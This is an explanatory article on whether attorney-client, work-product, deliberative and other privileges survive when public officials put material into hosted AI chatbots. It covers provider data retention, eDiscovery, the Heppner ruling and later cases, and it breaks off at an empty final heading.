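# Privilege and confidentiality when public officials use hosted AI models

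## What do these privileges protect, and where does a prompt go?

In the law of evidence, a privilege is a right to withhold information that a court or other authority could otherwise demand. Public officials in the United States rely mainly on five: attorney-client privilege, work-product protection, the deliberative process privilege, the presidential communications privilege and legislative privilege. The usual justification is that people ask for advice, give it and change their minds more freely when they do not expect an opponent to read the exchange later. Other countries have similar protections under other names, such as legal professional privilege in English law, which covers legal advice and litigation papers.

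Officials now do some of that asking and drafting with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. These are hosted models, which run on a provider's or cloud company's servers and which users reach over a network. The prompt is what the user sends, including any files, the output is what the model returns, and the chat log is the stored record of both. In 2025 the journalist Nate Sanford asked cities in Washington State for records of their AI use. Several complied, and according to a May 2026 brief from the National Association of Attorneys General, their responses showed wider use than he had expected.

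### The five privileges

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, which an opponent can still ask about even if the client has told them to a lawyer. The privilege belongs to the client, so when the client is an agency, the official who asked for the advice cannot claim it personally, and a later head of the agency can give it up. Courts do not weigh an opponent's need against the privilege, though it does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud. Clients most often lose it by showing the advice to an outsider.

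Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of current or expected litigation. The author need not be a lawyer, and both lawyer and client can assert the protection. An opponent can obtain factual work product by showing substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, but courts almost never order a party to hand over a lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories. Work-product protection also survives more sharing than the privilege for legal advice does. A party generally waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it.

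The deliberative process privilege belongs to the executive branch and covers opinions, recommendations and discussion that come before a decision. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes in *The Deliberative Process Privilege in Congress* that the privilege does not cover material that states or explains a decision already made, unless releasing it would effectively reveal the deliberations. It is mainly a common-law privilege, meaning judges developed it. It is also qualified, meaning a litigant with a strong enough need can overcome it. An agency can also lose the privilege by adopting a recommendation as its official reasoning or by sharing the document outside government.

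*Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) traces the presidential communications privilege to the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution and to the separation of powers. The privilege covers communications in which the President and close advisers work towards presidential decisions. It can also extend to facts and to documents written after the decision, which the deliberative process privilege generally does not cover. It is qualified, and the Watergate prosecutor overcame it in 1974 by showing a specific need for evidence in a criminal trial. Because the privilege protects the presidency rather than individual Presidents, a former President can still assert it over communications from their term. Success seems to depend heavily on whether the sitting President supports the claim. A President can waive the privilege, and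 publishing a document waives it for that document.

Legislative privilege is stronger for members of Congress than for state legislators. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress, and aides who do legislative work for them, from having to answer outside Congress for legislative acts such as drafting bills, voting and holding hearings. It does not cover press releases or help for constituents. Where the clause applies, a litigant cannot overcome it by showing need. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a member can waive it, but any waiver would require an explicit renunciation. State legislators in federal court have only a common-law privilege, which gives way to federal criminal prosecutions and sometimes to civil suits. Most state constitutions also protect them in state court.

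### Never attached, or attached and then lost

A privilege attaches when a communication meets its conditions. Waiver is the loss of a privilege that has attached. People discussing chatbots tend to confuse the two, asking whether using a chatbot "waives privilege" even when no privilege had attached.

When an official pastes a memo from the agency's lawyer into a chatbot, attorney-client privilege already covers the memo, and the dispute will be over whether pasting it counted as disclosure to an outsider. If the official instead asks the chatbot, before speaking to any lawyer, whether the agency may cancel a contract, no client and lawyer have communicated, so the official first has to explain why the privilege should cover the exchange at all. The deliberative process privilege does not require communication with a lawyer or other professional, and an official's own unfinished draft can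 qualify.

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, in part because Claude is not an attorney. The same month, a federal court in Michigan held that work-product protection covered a litigant's ChatGPT logs and that using the tool had not waived that protection. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that both cases involved consumer tools and neither involved an official.

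Whether a privilege was waived or never attached also affects which other documents are exposed. The party claiming a privilege has to show that it attached. If it did, deliberately disclosing some legal advice or work product can waive protection for undisclosed material on the same subject under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, where fairness requires reading the two together. Under the same rule, an accidental disclosure does not waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to correct the mistake. If the privilege never attached, the exchange itself is exposed, but that alone does not remove protection from other documents that are privileged in their own right.

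### Confidential, classified, privileged

Confidentiality is a duty not to disclose information. It can come from a contract, a professional rule or a statute, and a court can usually override it. If a vendor gives an agency its price list in confidence, the agency must not publish the list, but a judge can still order the agency to produce it in a lawsuit, perhaps under a protective order that limits who sees it. A communication often has to be confidential to be privileged, but confidentiality alone does not make it privileged.

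Secrecy classification is a decision by the executive branch that releasing information would damage national security. It governs who may see the information and on which computer systems. In the US system, "Confidential" is the name of the lowest of three classification levels. Information can be classified without being privileged, such as a satellite photograph that contains no legal advice or deliberation, or privileged without being classified, such as an agency lawyer's memo about a parking contract. An official who puts classified material into an unapproved chatbot has broken security rules whether or not any privilege survives, and a provider's promise of confidentiality does not settle either question.

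### From the keyboard to the server

Suppose the official with the contract to cancel wants help writing the justification. The official types a question, attaches the draft, and lets the assistant search a mailbox for complaints about the vendor. All of this ends up in the prompt. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish what users supply from what the system retrieves. Retrieved material is the bigger problem for privilege because the user may not know what is in it. Microsoft 365 Copilot can draw on emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, so a one-line question could pull in a lawyer's email that the official had forgotten about. ChatGPT can also connect to Gmail, Google Drive and calendars. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, material it has fetched stays in the conversation after the user disconnects the app, and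 the user has to delete the conversation to remove it.

The prompt then travels to the provider. Providers encrypt it in transit and in storage, but the servers that run the model have to process it as readable text. Copilot Chat is the version of Microsoft's Copilot that does not search an organisation's files by itself. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, a Copilot Chat prompt goes first to coordinating software, which runs safety checks. If web search is on, that software also writes a query and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which operates outside the protected service and under different terms. The query contains no user or organisation identifier and is normally only a few words long. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about a possible acquisition of a fictional company, Fabrikam, and Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Neither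 query includes the acquisition, although a series of such searches could hint at one.

Before the user sees the model's answer, Copilot Chat saves the prompt and answer in Exchange, the organisation's email system, where investigators can search them. The attached file goes to the user's OneDrive.

### The copies that stay behind

The most visible copy of a prompt is in the chat history. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workplace policy removes them, and archiving a chat does not affect how long it is kept. A file saved to ChatGPT's library remains after the chat that used it is deleted. Many people also publish chats through sharing links. Mireshghallah and Li report that such links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

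Business accounts give the employer a copy as well. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Users and ordinary administrators cannot open this folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which organisations use to collect evidence. If the organisation keeps messages for 30 days, a prompt that an official deletes on day 10 remains searchable until a few days after the 30 days end. Even under a one-day retention policy, deletion can take 16 days to finish, and a legal hold, an instruction to preserve evidence, stops it altogether. If the employer has set it to do so, the same system can capture what staff type into consumer ChatGPT, Google Gemini or DeepSeek, so the agency may have a log even when an official uses a personal account.

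davidrobbins (2026), a Microsoft employee writing under that username, lists further places to look in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*. Copilot's "memories", the facts it saves about a user, sit among the mailbox's contacts, and deleting the chat they came from does not remove them. Legal holds do not preserve them either. When Copilot takes part in the chat of a Teams meeting, copies go into the mailbox of every attendee. The audit log, by contrast, records when someone used Copilot and in which application, without the words.

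OpenAI and Anthropic offer employers similar access. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for Enterprise customers for 30 days, though customers can download them continuously to keep them longer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of sessions that staff run on their own machines, in tools such as its coding assistant Claude Code, stay available to the employer for six years unless the employer has chosen a different limit.

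Providers also keep copies to detect abuse. Developers and many organisations reach models through an API, which connects their own software to the provider's system. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may include the full text of prompts and outputs. If automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage rules, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, for both business and consumer accounts. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, which prevents many of these copies. But since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them, though it exempts some organisations.

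People may read the chats a provider keeps. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside contractors look at consumer chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support or fix problems, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. It warns users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". Anthropic's rule for consumer chats is narrower. By default, it allows access only to review feedback the user has agreed to share or to enforce its usage policy. Presumably nobody reads most chats, but a court may still care that the provider has reserved the right to look when a privilege depends on confidentiality.

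The type of account matters most for training. OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and by default it does not train on business accounts. If a user's settings allow training, Anthropic may keep consumer chats for up to five years in a form that does not identify the user, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained. Feedback buttons are an exception that users can easily miss. Mireshghallah and Li found that in 2025 OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation once the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user had opted out. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, including on business accounts.

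When a user deletes a chat, both companies remove it from view immediately and from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Those exceptions can be broad. From May until late September 2025, a court order in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI required the company to keep consumer chats that users had deleted, even though those users were not parties to the case.

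Government accounts mostly follow the business pattern. Microsoft's US government edition of Copilot runs inside the agency's own section of a government cloud, and Microsoft (2024) announced that Copilot Chat would reach those customers with web search off by default, to keep sensitive material inside that section. This reduces what outsiders hold, but it also leaves the agency with a searchable archive of its staff's prompts, which helps anyone with a legal right to the agency's records. The outsider can also vary. For example, when an agency uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the data instead of Anthropic.

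### Who might ask for the log

An opposing litigant will usually ask the agency first, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The agency may be able to claim any of the five privileges, but it normally has to list what it withholds and why. Getting evidence from the provider is harder, partly because of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that limits what service providers may disclose.

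Prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, and may not need to go to the provider. In the New York case, agents found the defendant's Claude documents on devices they seized from the defendant's home. Officials also have less protection than private clients in criminal investigations. Three federal appeals courts have refused to let government lawyers withhold their advice from a federal grand jury, and one has taken the opposite view.

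Individual committees of Congress claim a power that courts lack, to decide which common-law privileges to recognise, if any, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* (2025). Co-Equal's *Precedent Regarding Claims of Attorney-Client Privilege in Congressional Investigations* (2019) takes the same position, citing the Congressional Research Service. However, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a 2020 Supreme Court opinion that recipients of congressional subpoenas have "long been understood" to keep common-law privileges, including attorney-client privilege. The law review article *House Rules* (2022) calls the remark surprising, since nobody in the case was relying on that privilege and the Court had never before treated it as overriding Congress's power over its own investigations. An agency that shows its legal advice to a court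 only under protest may therefore find that a committee rejects the same objection. Constitutional privileges are harder for a committee to reject.

Under public-records laws such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records without filing a lawsuit or giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions are based on the privileges, so an agency that could withhold an AI log from a litigant may also be able to withhold it from a journalist. FOIA does not cover Congress, the courts or the President's closest staff. State laws vary, and the National Association of Attorneys General advises state offices to tell staff that their AI logs may be subject to disclosure.

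Foreign governments have the least reason to respect these privileges. OpenAI stores consumer content in the United States and around the world. A foreign authority that demands it from a company within its reach will proceed under its own law, and the local courts will decide how far to honour an American privilege. Privilege is a rule about evidence, so it does not stop spies from stealing the content. Governments manage that risk through security controls and, for the most sensitive material, classification.

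## Does sharing legal advice with a chatbot waive attorney-client privilege?

Most of the argument over this question concerns a single case in the federal district court in Manhattan, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Judge Jed Rakoff held that privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude, in what he took to be the first ruling of its kind in the country. Nearly all of the opinion concerns exchanges that had never been privileged. An official is more likely to paste in advice that a lawyer has already given, which the opinion addresses only in a footnote.

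### What happened in Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive of several companies, of defrauding investors in one of them, GWG Holdings, of more than $150 million. In 2025, after a grand jury had subpoenaed him and he knew he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. He already had lawyers, but they had not asked him to do this. FBI agents seized documents and devices from his home around the time of his arrest that November, and his lawyers told the government that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to read those until the judge ruled.

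Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in things they had told him, had created the documents in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude, which hurt his claim at almost every step. On February 6, 2026, the government asked for a ruling. Rakoff ruled from the bench four days later and published his reasons on February 17. Heppner never had the chance to file a brief in opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026), an article by three Milbank lawyers.

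### Why the exchanges were not privileged

Rakoff considered each of the usual conditions for the privilege. The communication must involve a lawyer, be confidential, and be made to get or give legal advice. He found at least two of these conditions missing, and perhaps all three.

For Rakoff, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. Some commentators had argued that typing a prompt is more like using a word processor than talking to somebody, so it should not matter whether the chatbot has a law licence. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make anything privileged either. Drawing on an essay by the law professor Ira Robbins, he added that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship. For legal advice, that means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

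He also found that the exchanges were not confidential because Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Under the February 2025 version of Anthropic's privacy policy, which he cited, the company collected prompts and outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities", even without a subpoena. The Milbank lawyers point out that the government quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without producing evidence of which terms governed Heppner's account.

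Rakoff considered purpose a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the purpose of talking to them. But because he had done so on his own initiative, Rakoff thought the question was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. The evidence for this was that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This seems the weakest part of the opinion, because Claude's answer to prosecutors in 2026 is poor evidence of what Heppner wanted from it in 2025. Courts usually ask what the client reasonably believed, and they protect a client who confides in an impostor posing as a lawyer, as Roth and Wexler point out in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. But few people could reasonably believe that Claude was a lawyer.

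Sending the documents to counsel afterwards did not help because, as Rakoff wrote, unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client shares them with a lawyer. This old rule is rarely disputed, since without it a company could hide its accounts by sending them to its law firm. If an official asks a chatbot whether the agency may cancel a contract and then emails the chat to the agency's lawyer, the email asking for advice is protected, but the original log is not.

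Rakoff's ruling on confidentiality may matter more than his statement about lawyers suggests. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, said in a 2006 case, United States v. DeFonte, that privilege can cover notes a client writes for a meeting with a lawyer, even though the client is not writing to the lawyer at the time. Rakoff distinguished such notes because Heppner "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". If Claude had not counted as a third party, Heppner would have had a respectable argument that the documents were notes for his lawyers, and Claude's lack of a law licence would not have rebutted it.

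Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped once he found there was no lawyer in the exchange. They compare Heppner to someone who searches Google for defence strategies or talks the case over with a knowledgeable friend. They also suggest that the same material on a legal pad would probably have been unprotected if agents had found it before Heppner handed it over. The Milbank lawyers disagree, arguing that courts have long protected a client's agenda for a meeting with counsel. DeFonte supports them, at least where the client wrote the notes to brief a lawyer and then did so.

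### The footnote on waiver

Heppner's lawyers also suggested, "in passing" according to Rakoff, that the documents were privileged because they incorporated information the lawyers had given him. Rakoff wrote in his third footnote that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and its provider, just as he would have by telling any other outsider. He added that, given the privacy policy, Heppner could not reasonably have expected the information to stay confidential.

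These two remarks could support waivers of very different breadth. If every provider counts as an outsider, pasting a lawyer's memo into any hosted model gives up the privilege whatever the contract's terms, and an agency's business account is no safer than a free one. If the waiver depends on the privacy policy, sharing the memo with a provider that has promised not to train on it or pass it on may not destroy confidentiality. Rakoff did not have to choose, since Heppner lost either way. The main text of the opinion points towards the narrower reading, because Rakoff wrote that confidentiality failed "not merely because" Heppner had used a third party's platform but also because of the policy. The Milbank lawyers read it that way too, and think that using an enterprise service with strong confidentiality terms would not count as disclosure to a third party.

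Other judges have good reasons to treat the footnote cautiously. Rakoff had already found the exchanges unprivileged, so he did not need the footnote to decide the motion. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* notes that the factual record on waiver was limited. Rakoff did not address, for example, whether Heppner was preparing a communication for his lawyer, what the terms of service said about confidentiality or how prominently. As a trial judge, he also cannot bind any other court. Shaw (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, observes that he did not hold that using generative AI always waives privilege. She lists the effects of a non-public tool and of a different provider's privacy policy among the open questions.

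It is also unclear what Heppner waived. Roth and Wexler argue that the case was not about waiving privilege in his conversations with his lawyers. They imagine a client who tells a lawyer "I robbed the bank" and writes the same confession in a diary that night. Police who find the diary can use it, but finding it does not entitle them to question the lawyer. The footnote does not fit easily with this account because it expressly says that Heppner waived privilege in the information he typed. The diary comparison also leaves out the AI provider, which might count as a second reader.

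Whether the disclosure waives privilege in the advice itself matters less when an official pastes in a whole memo, because an opponent who gets the log can read the memo there. It matters more if the official pastes only two paragraphs or paraphrases the conclusion. Under Roth and Wexler's approach, the opponent would get the log, including the paraphrase. If the disclosure waived privilege in the advice itself, the opponent could also ask the agency for the full memo and perhaps for other advice on the same subject.

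### Is a chatbot different from cloud email?

If a provider's reserved right to look at content or hand it over is enough to destroy confidentiality, the privilege in much of the government's email is also in doubt, because agencies already keep a great deal of legal advice on other companies' servers. This is Curl and Kshirsagar's main objection. They say that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology services have terms similar to Anthropic's, and that courts have still allowed law firms and companies to store privileged documents in the cloud as long as the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R of 2017 similarly allows lawyers to send client information over the internet if they take reasonable care, including checking the vendor.

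Courts have also tended to consider what users expected rather than what written policies or terms allowed. In 2010, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that an employer's monitoring policy did not remove privilege from emails an employee sent to a lawyer from a personal account on a work laptop. In 2024, the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service did not eliminate a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in email. The 2024 case concerned the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches, not privilege, but the Second Circuit would hear an appeal from Rakoff's ruling.

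Some critics go further and deny that typing into a chatbot discloses anything to anyone. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company that serves courts, argue that an outsider's knowledge matters because the outsider might testify, have to produce the information, or choose to pass it on, and that software can do none of these. Guo's essay *United States v. Heppner* (2026), on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also treats the chatbot as a tool. According to Roth and Wexler, Guo compares it to a client's notepad and cites cases in which privilege covered notes that clients had made for their lawyers in Google Docs and Google Slides, without the courts asking whether Google was a lawyer.

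Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend Rakoff. They accept that chatbot terms resemble those of cloud services that courts have found compatible with confidentiality. But they argue that a storage service holds a document, while a provider that trains on prompts may build a model capable of reproducing them for a stranger. They cite experiments that extracted training data from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and a January 2026 paper that recovered substantial parts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other commercial models. They also note that some chatbots now keep a memory across conversations, which makes it harder to say that software cannot recall what a client told it.

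The training argument has merit, but the risk for any one memo is probably very small. Models reproduce text most readily when it is distinctive or occurs many times in their training data, as popular books do. Langan and colleagues themselves call the risk theoretical and accept that a court might find it small enough to be reasonable. Roth and Wexler add that the law requires only that the client take reasonable steps to keep the secret. The argument also does not apply to users who have opted out of training or to most business accounts, so it distinguishes some chatbot accounts from others more than it distinguishes chatbots from email.

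The Milbank lawyers have a better reason for treating consumer chatbots as less confidential than email. They report that OpenAI's consumer terms let it disclose chats to government authorities, "industry peers, or other third parties" at its sole discretion, and that Anthropic's allow any disclosure the law permits. Opting out of training does not remove these rights. Google promises to disclose chats only when a legal demand reasonably requires it, though it trains on consumer chats and warns users that reviewers may read them. The lawyers also think that the Stored Communications Act, which protects email from civil subpoenas, probably does not cover consumer chatbots. On this evidence, a lawyer's memo has weaker protection in a personal ChatGPT account than in Gmail. A memo in an agency's business account, under a contract that forbids training and limits disclosure, looks much more like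 ordinary government email, and a court that found waiver there would have to explain why the email was still privileged.

### The lawyer's agent

Attorney-client privilege has long covered secretaries, clerks and interpreters, because lawyers cannot work without their help. United States v. Kovel, a 1961 Second Circuit decision, extended the idea to experts. Louis Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what a client had said to him, and the trial judge sent him to prison for contempt. The appeals court set the order aside. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that complicated accounts are like a foreign language to some lawyers, so an accountant who helps a lawyer understand the client's finances plays much the same part as an interpreter. He added that there is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's own advice rather than the lawyer's.

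Rakoff left open the possibility that this doctrine could cover a chatbot. If counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, he wrote, Claude "might arguably be said" to have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. That question was not before him, and his suggestion is in tension with his earlier statement that no relationship of trust could exist between a user and Claude, because an accountant in Kovel's position owes duties that software cannot owe. Curl and Kshirsagar see a contradiction, since Rakoff treats Claude as software when asking whether it is a lawyer and as something close to a person when asking whether Heppner had disclosed his secrets.

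Lawyers who want to rely on the remark will need a record that they gave the direction. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* warns that labelling a client's research "for counsel's use" afterwards will not be enough, and that the attorney must direct every step. The Milbank lawyers suggest that where employees can put legal questions to a chatbot, the organisation's lawyers should control the tool and receive summaries of the queries so they can follow up. They concede that no court has tested this arrangement.

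Roth and Wexler think the emphasis on direction is a mistake. They argue that the cases depend on whether the outsider was necessary for the client to get legal services from the lawyer, regardless of who brought the outsider in. Under Kovel, an interpreter the client brings along is no different from one the lawyer sends for. Roth and Wexler think a client who used a chatbot to organise records or put a problem into terms a lawyer would understand should at least have the chance to prove that it was necessary. They do not claim that Heppner would have succeeded.

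Courts differ on how strict the test is. Friendly's wording was "necessary, or at least highly useful". The First Circuit requires the outsider to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialised purpose, and says that convenience is not enough. The Second Circuit held in 1999 that a lawyer's talks with an investment banker did not become privileged just by significantly helping the lawyer advise the client. These rulings make it harder to claim privilege for chatbot conversations, because people often use chatbots for convenience.

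An agency's lawyer advising on cancelling a contract might ask the programme manager to have the agency's AI tool turn 4,000 emails with the vendor into a timeline. Because the lawyer asked for the timeline and needs it to give advice, the tool's role is close to Kovel's. If the manager later asks the tool whether the lawyer's memo is right, the manager is seeking the tool's opinion, and Friendly's limit applies. Roth and Wexler also say that clients cannot expect protection every time they ask a chatbot for a second opinion. The agency may still argue that the memo in the prompt remains privileged because the tool is confidential, but it will have more trouble protecting the answer.

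A government lawyer's own use of AI should be easier to defend. Courts have held that the privilege covers legal research a lawyer does for a client, even though searching Westlaw, a legal database, reveals something about the client's problem to its owner. Shaw nonetheless lists a lawyer's own use of generative AI among the questions Heppner did not settle.

### Rulings since Heppner

Users have done better in cases about work product, beginning with Warner v. Gilbarco, the Michigan decision on ChatGPT logs. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, count four civil decisions by mid-June 2026 that protected AI-assisted work product and distinguished Heppner. In one of them, Assini v. Hayward, Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state trial judge, compared using ChatGPT to storing files in the cloud and thought it "entirely reasonable" for people to expect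 some privacy and confidentiality from such tools. Rakoff, by contrast, had found that Heppner could have no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Fischer's view matters for legal advice too, but she was not deciding an attorney-client claim, and the rules on work product are more forgiving about disclosure.

United States v. Kim, also in Rakoff's court, raised the question more directly. The government sought the defendant's ChatGPT exchanges from OpenAI, and on June 15, 2026, Kim's lawyers asked another judge, Lorna Schofield, to block the demand. They argued that the results would reveal "the substance of privileged communications" between Kim and counsel (Inner City Press, 2026). Schofield told OpenAI to hold off while she considered the motion, then denied it on June 22. The denial does not mean she agreed with Rakoff about privilege, because courts have consistently refused to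 block a warrant in advance on privilege grounds, as Roth and Wexler explain. A defendant can still raise the privilege later to limit which of the seized material prosecutors may read.

Heppner was later convicted of fraud, so he may be able to appeal to the Second Circuit. Roth and Wexler's September 2026 survey of the cases includes no appellate ruling on whether attorney-client privilege can cover a chat with an AI model.

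*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 order in Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark suit in which a man representing himself had let OpenAI's Codex agent work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, since the files stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access amounted to submitting the files. The ruling concerned a protective order rather than privilege, but if a court took the same view of privileged documents, an official could disclose legal advice by connecting an assistant to a folder, without pasting anything.

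Under guidance published in October 2025, judges in Britain should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world. Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege*, reports that in April 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, held in Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department that a lawyer had waived privilege by uploading client letters to a public AI tool, and that it distinguished public tools from closed enterprise ones. This distinction fits English law, which has long let clients show advice to a chosen outsider in confidence and keep the privilege against everyone else, so the terms on which the provider receives the advice matter a great deal. But describing the use of a public chatbot as publication to the world is an overstatement, since most prompts stay in a private account, and a higher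 court may revisit the point.

English law can also give officials less protection, even before any AI is involved. In the Three Rivers litigation over the Bank of England, the Court of Appeal held in 2003 that only the small unit responsible for dealing with the Bank's lawyers counted as the client. Legal advice privilege did not cover other employees' communications, even those prepared for the lawyers. An official outside such a unit who uses a chatbot to draft a briefing for the legal team may therefore have no privilege to waive.

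### When the client is an agency

Unlike Heppner, who gave up his own privilege, an official usually does not own the privilege, because the agency is the client. The Supreme Court held in 1985, in a case about a bankrupt company, that the power to waive a corporation's privilege belongs to its current management, and courts have applied the same rule to public bodies. In Ross v. City of Memphis (2005), the Sixth Circuit held that the city's police director could not waive the city's privilege by arguing in his own defense that he had followed the advice of the city's lawyers. In a federal agency, the power to waive normally belongs to the agency head and officials to whom the head has delegated it.

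An agency could therefore argue that a programme manager who pasted a legal memo into a personal ChatGPT account had waived nothing, because the manager had no authority to waive privilege. Roth and Wexler make a similar point about lawyers, citing a 2018 Seventh Circuit decision that a lawyer's accidental email had not waived the University of Illinois's privilege. Lack of authority seems to be an agency's best answer to Rakoff's footnote, but the argument will not always succeed. An agency that has approved a tool for legal material can hardly call the disclosure unauthorised, and will have to rely on its contract with the provider. If an agency knew its staff used consumer chatbots for such work and did nothing to stop them, a judge may blame it for carelessness.

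Confidentiality can also fail inside the agency. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency claiming the privilege must show that it limited the advice to people authorised to speak or act for the agency on the subject. Under that test, a lawyer's memo in a folder open to 3,000 employees is at risk even without an AI assistant. An assistant that searches every file a user may open, and quotes from those files in answers to unrelated questions, makes it more likely that employees without that authority will read the memo, and it leaves a log showing that they did.

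Officials with personal legal problems are in a worse position. The Milbank lawyers describe a company executive with a personal lawyer during an investigation. The executive cannot safely use the company's chatbot to prepare for meetings, because the company controls that data, or a consumer chatbot, because of Heppner. The same holds for an official facing an inspector general or a prosecutor. The Milbank lawyers suggest that the personal lawyer should supply a separate enterprise account and record the instruction to use it, and that an employer's chatbot should tell users that any privilege belongs to the employer.

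Federal Rule of Evidence 502 does not protect an agency whose employee pastes a memo into a chatbot by mistake during ordinary work. Its protection for accidental disclosures by holders who took reasonable care covers only a disclosure "made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency", and a prompt sent to OpenAI or Anthropic in those circumstances does not qualify. The same restriction applies to the part of the rule that limits how far a deliberate waiver extends to other documents. Common-law rules apply to these prompts instead, and they vary from court to court.

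The D.C. Circuit held in 1989 that even an accidental disclosure waives privilege, and that the waiver extends to other communications on the same subject. The Second Circuit was more lenient in 1987, after the lawyer Alan Dershowitz published a book about defending Claus von Bülow. It held that the book had waived privilege only in the conversations it disclosed, because nobody had used them in court. If both precedents still govern disclosures outside Rule 502, an official who pastes legal advice into a chatbot could waive privilege over the agency's other advice on the same subject in Washington, but only over the pasted text in New York. Under another part of Rule 502, an agency already in litigation could ask a federal judge to order that disclosures "connected with the litigation" do not waive privilege, and to name the agency's AI tools in the order. The order would not cover prompts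 from everyday work outside the lawsuit.

### Grand juries

Many officials would have little privilege to waive in a federal grand jury investigation. The D.C. Circuit held in In re Lindsey (1998) that Bruce Lindsey, a deputy White House counsel, could not rely on the government's attorney-client privilege to withhold evidence of possible federal crimes by officials. The court reasoned that government lawyers serve the public and have no duty to protect wrongdoers from exposure. It also cited a federal statute that requires executive branch agencies to report crimes by their employees to the Attorney General. The Eighth Circuit had ruled similarly in 1997 on White House lawyers' notes of meetings with Hillary Clinton, and the Seventh Circuit did so in 2002 in a case about a lawyer for Illinois's secretary of state.

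The Second Circuit disagreed in 2005. Prosecutors wanted testimony from the former chief legal counsel to the governor of Connecticut, and the court upheld the privilege. It reasoned that the public interest is served when officials get full and frank legal advice, and noted that Connecticut had passed a statute protecting such communications. This reasoning may not fully apply to federal officials, who are subject to the reporting statute that influenced the D.C. Circuit.

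These cases concern federal criminal investigations, and agencies keep the privilege in civil suits and under public-records laws. The cases affect how much protection an agency could lose through an ill-judged prompt. In Washington, D.C., a grand jury could demand the lawyer's advice even if no official had used a chatbot. In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont and includes Rakoff's court, the advice would normally stay protected, so a grand jury might get it only because someone had pasted it into Claude.

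### What government lawyers must do

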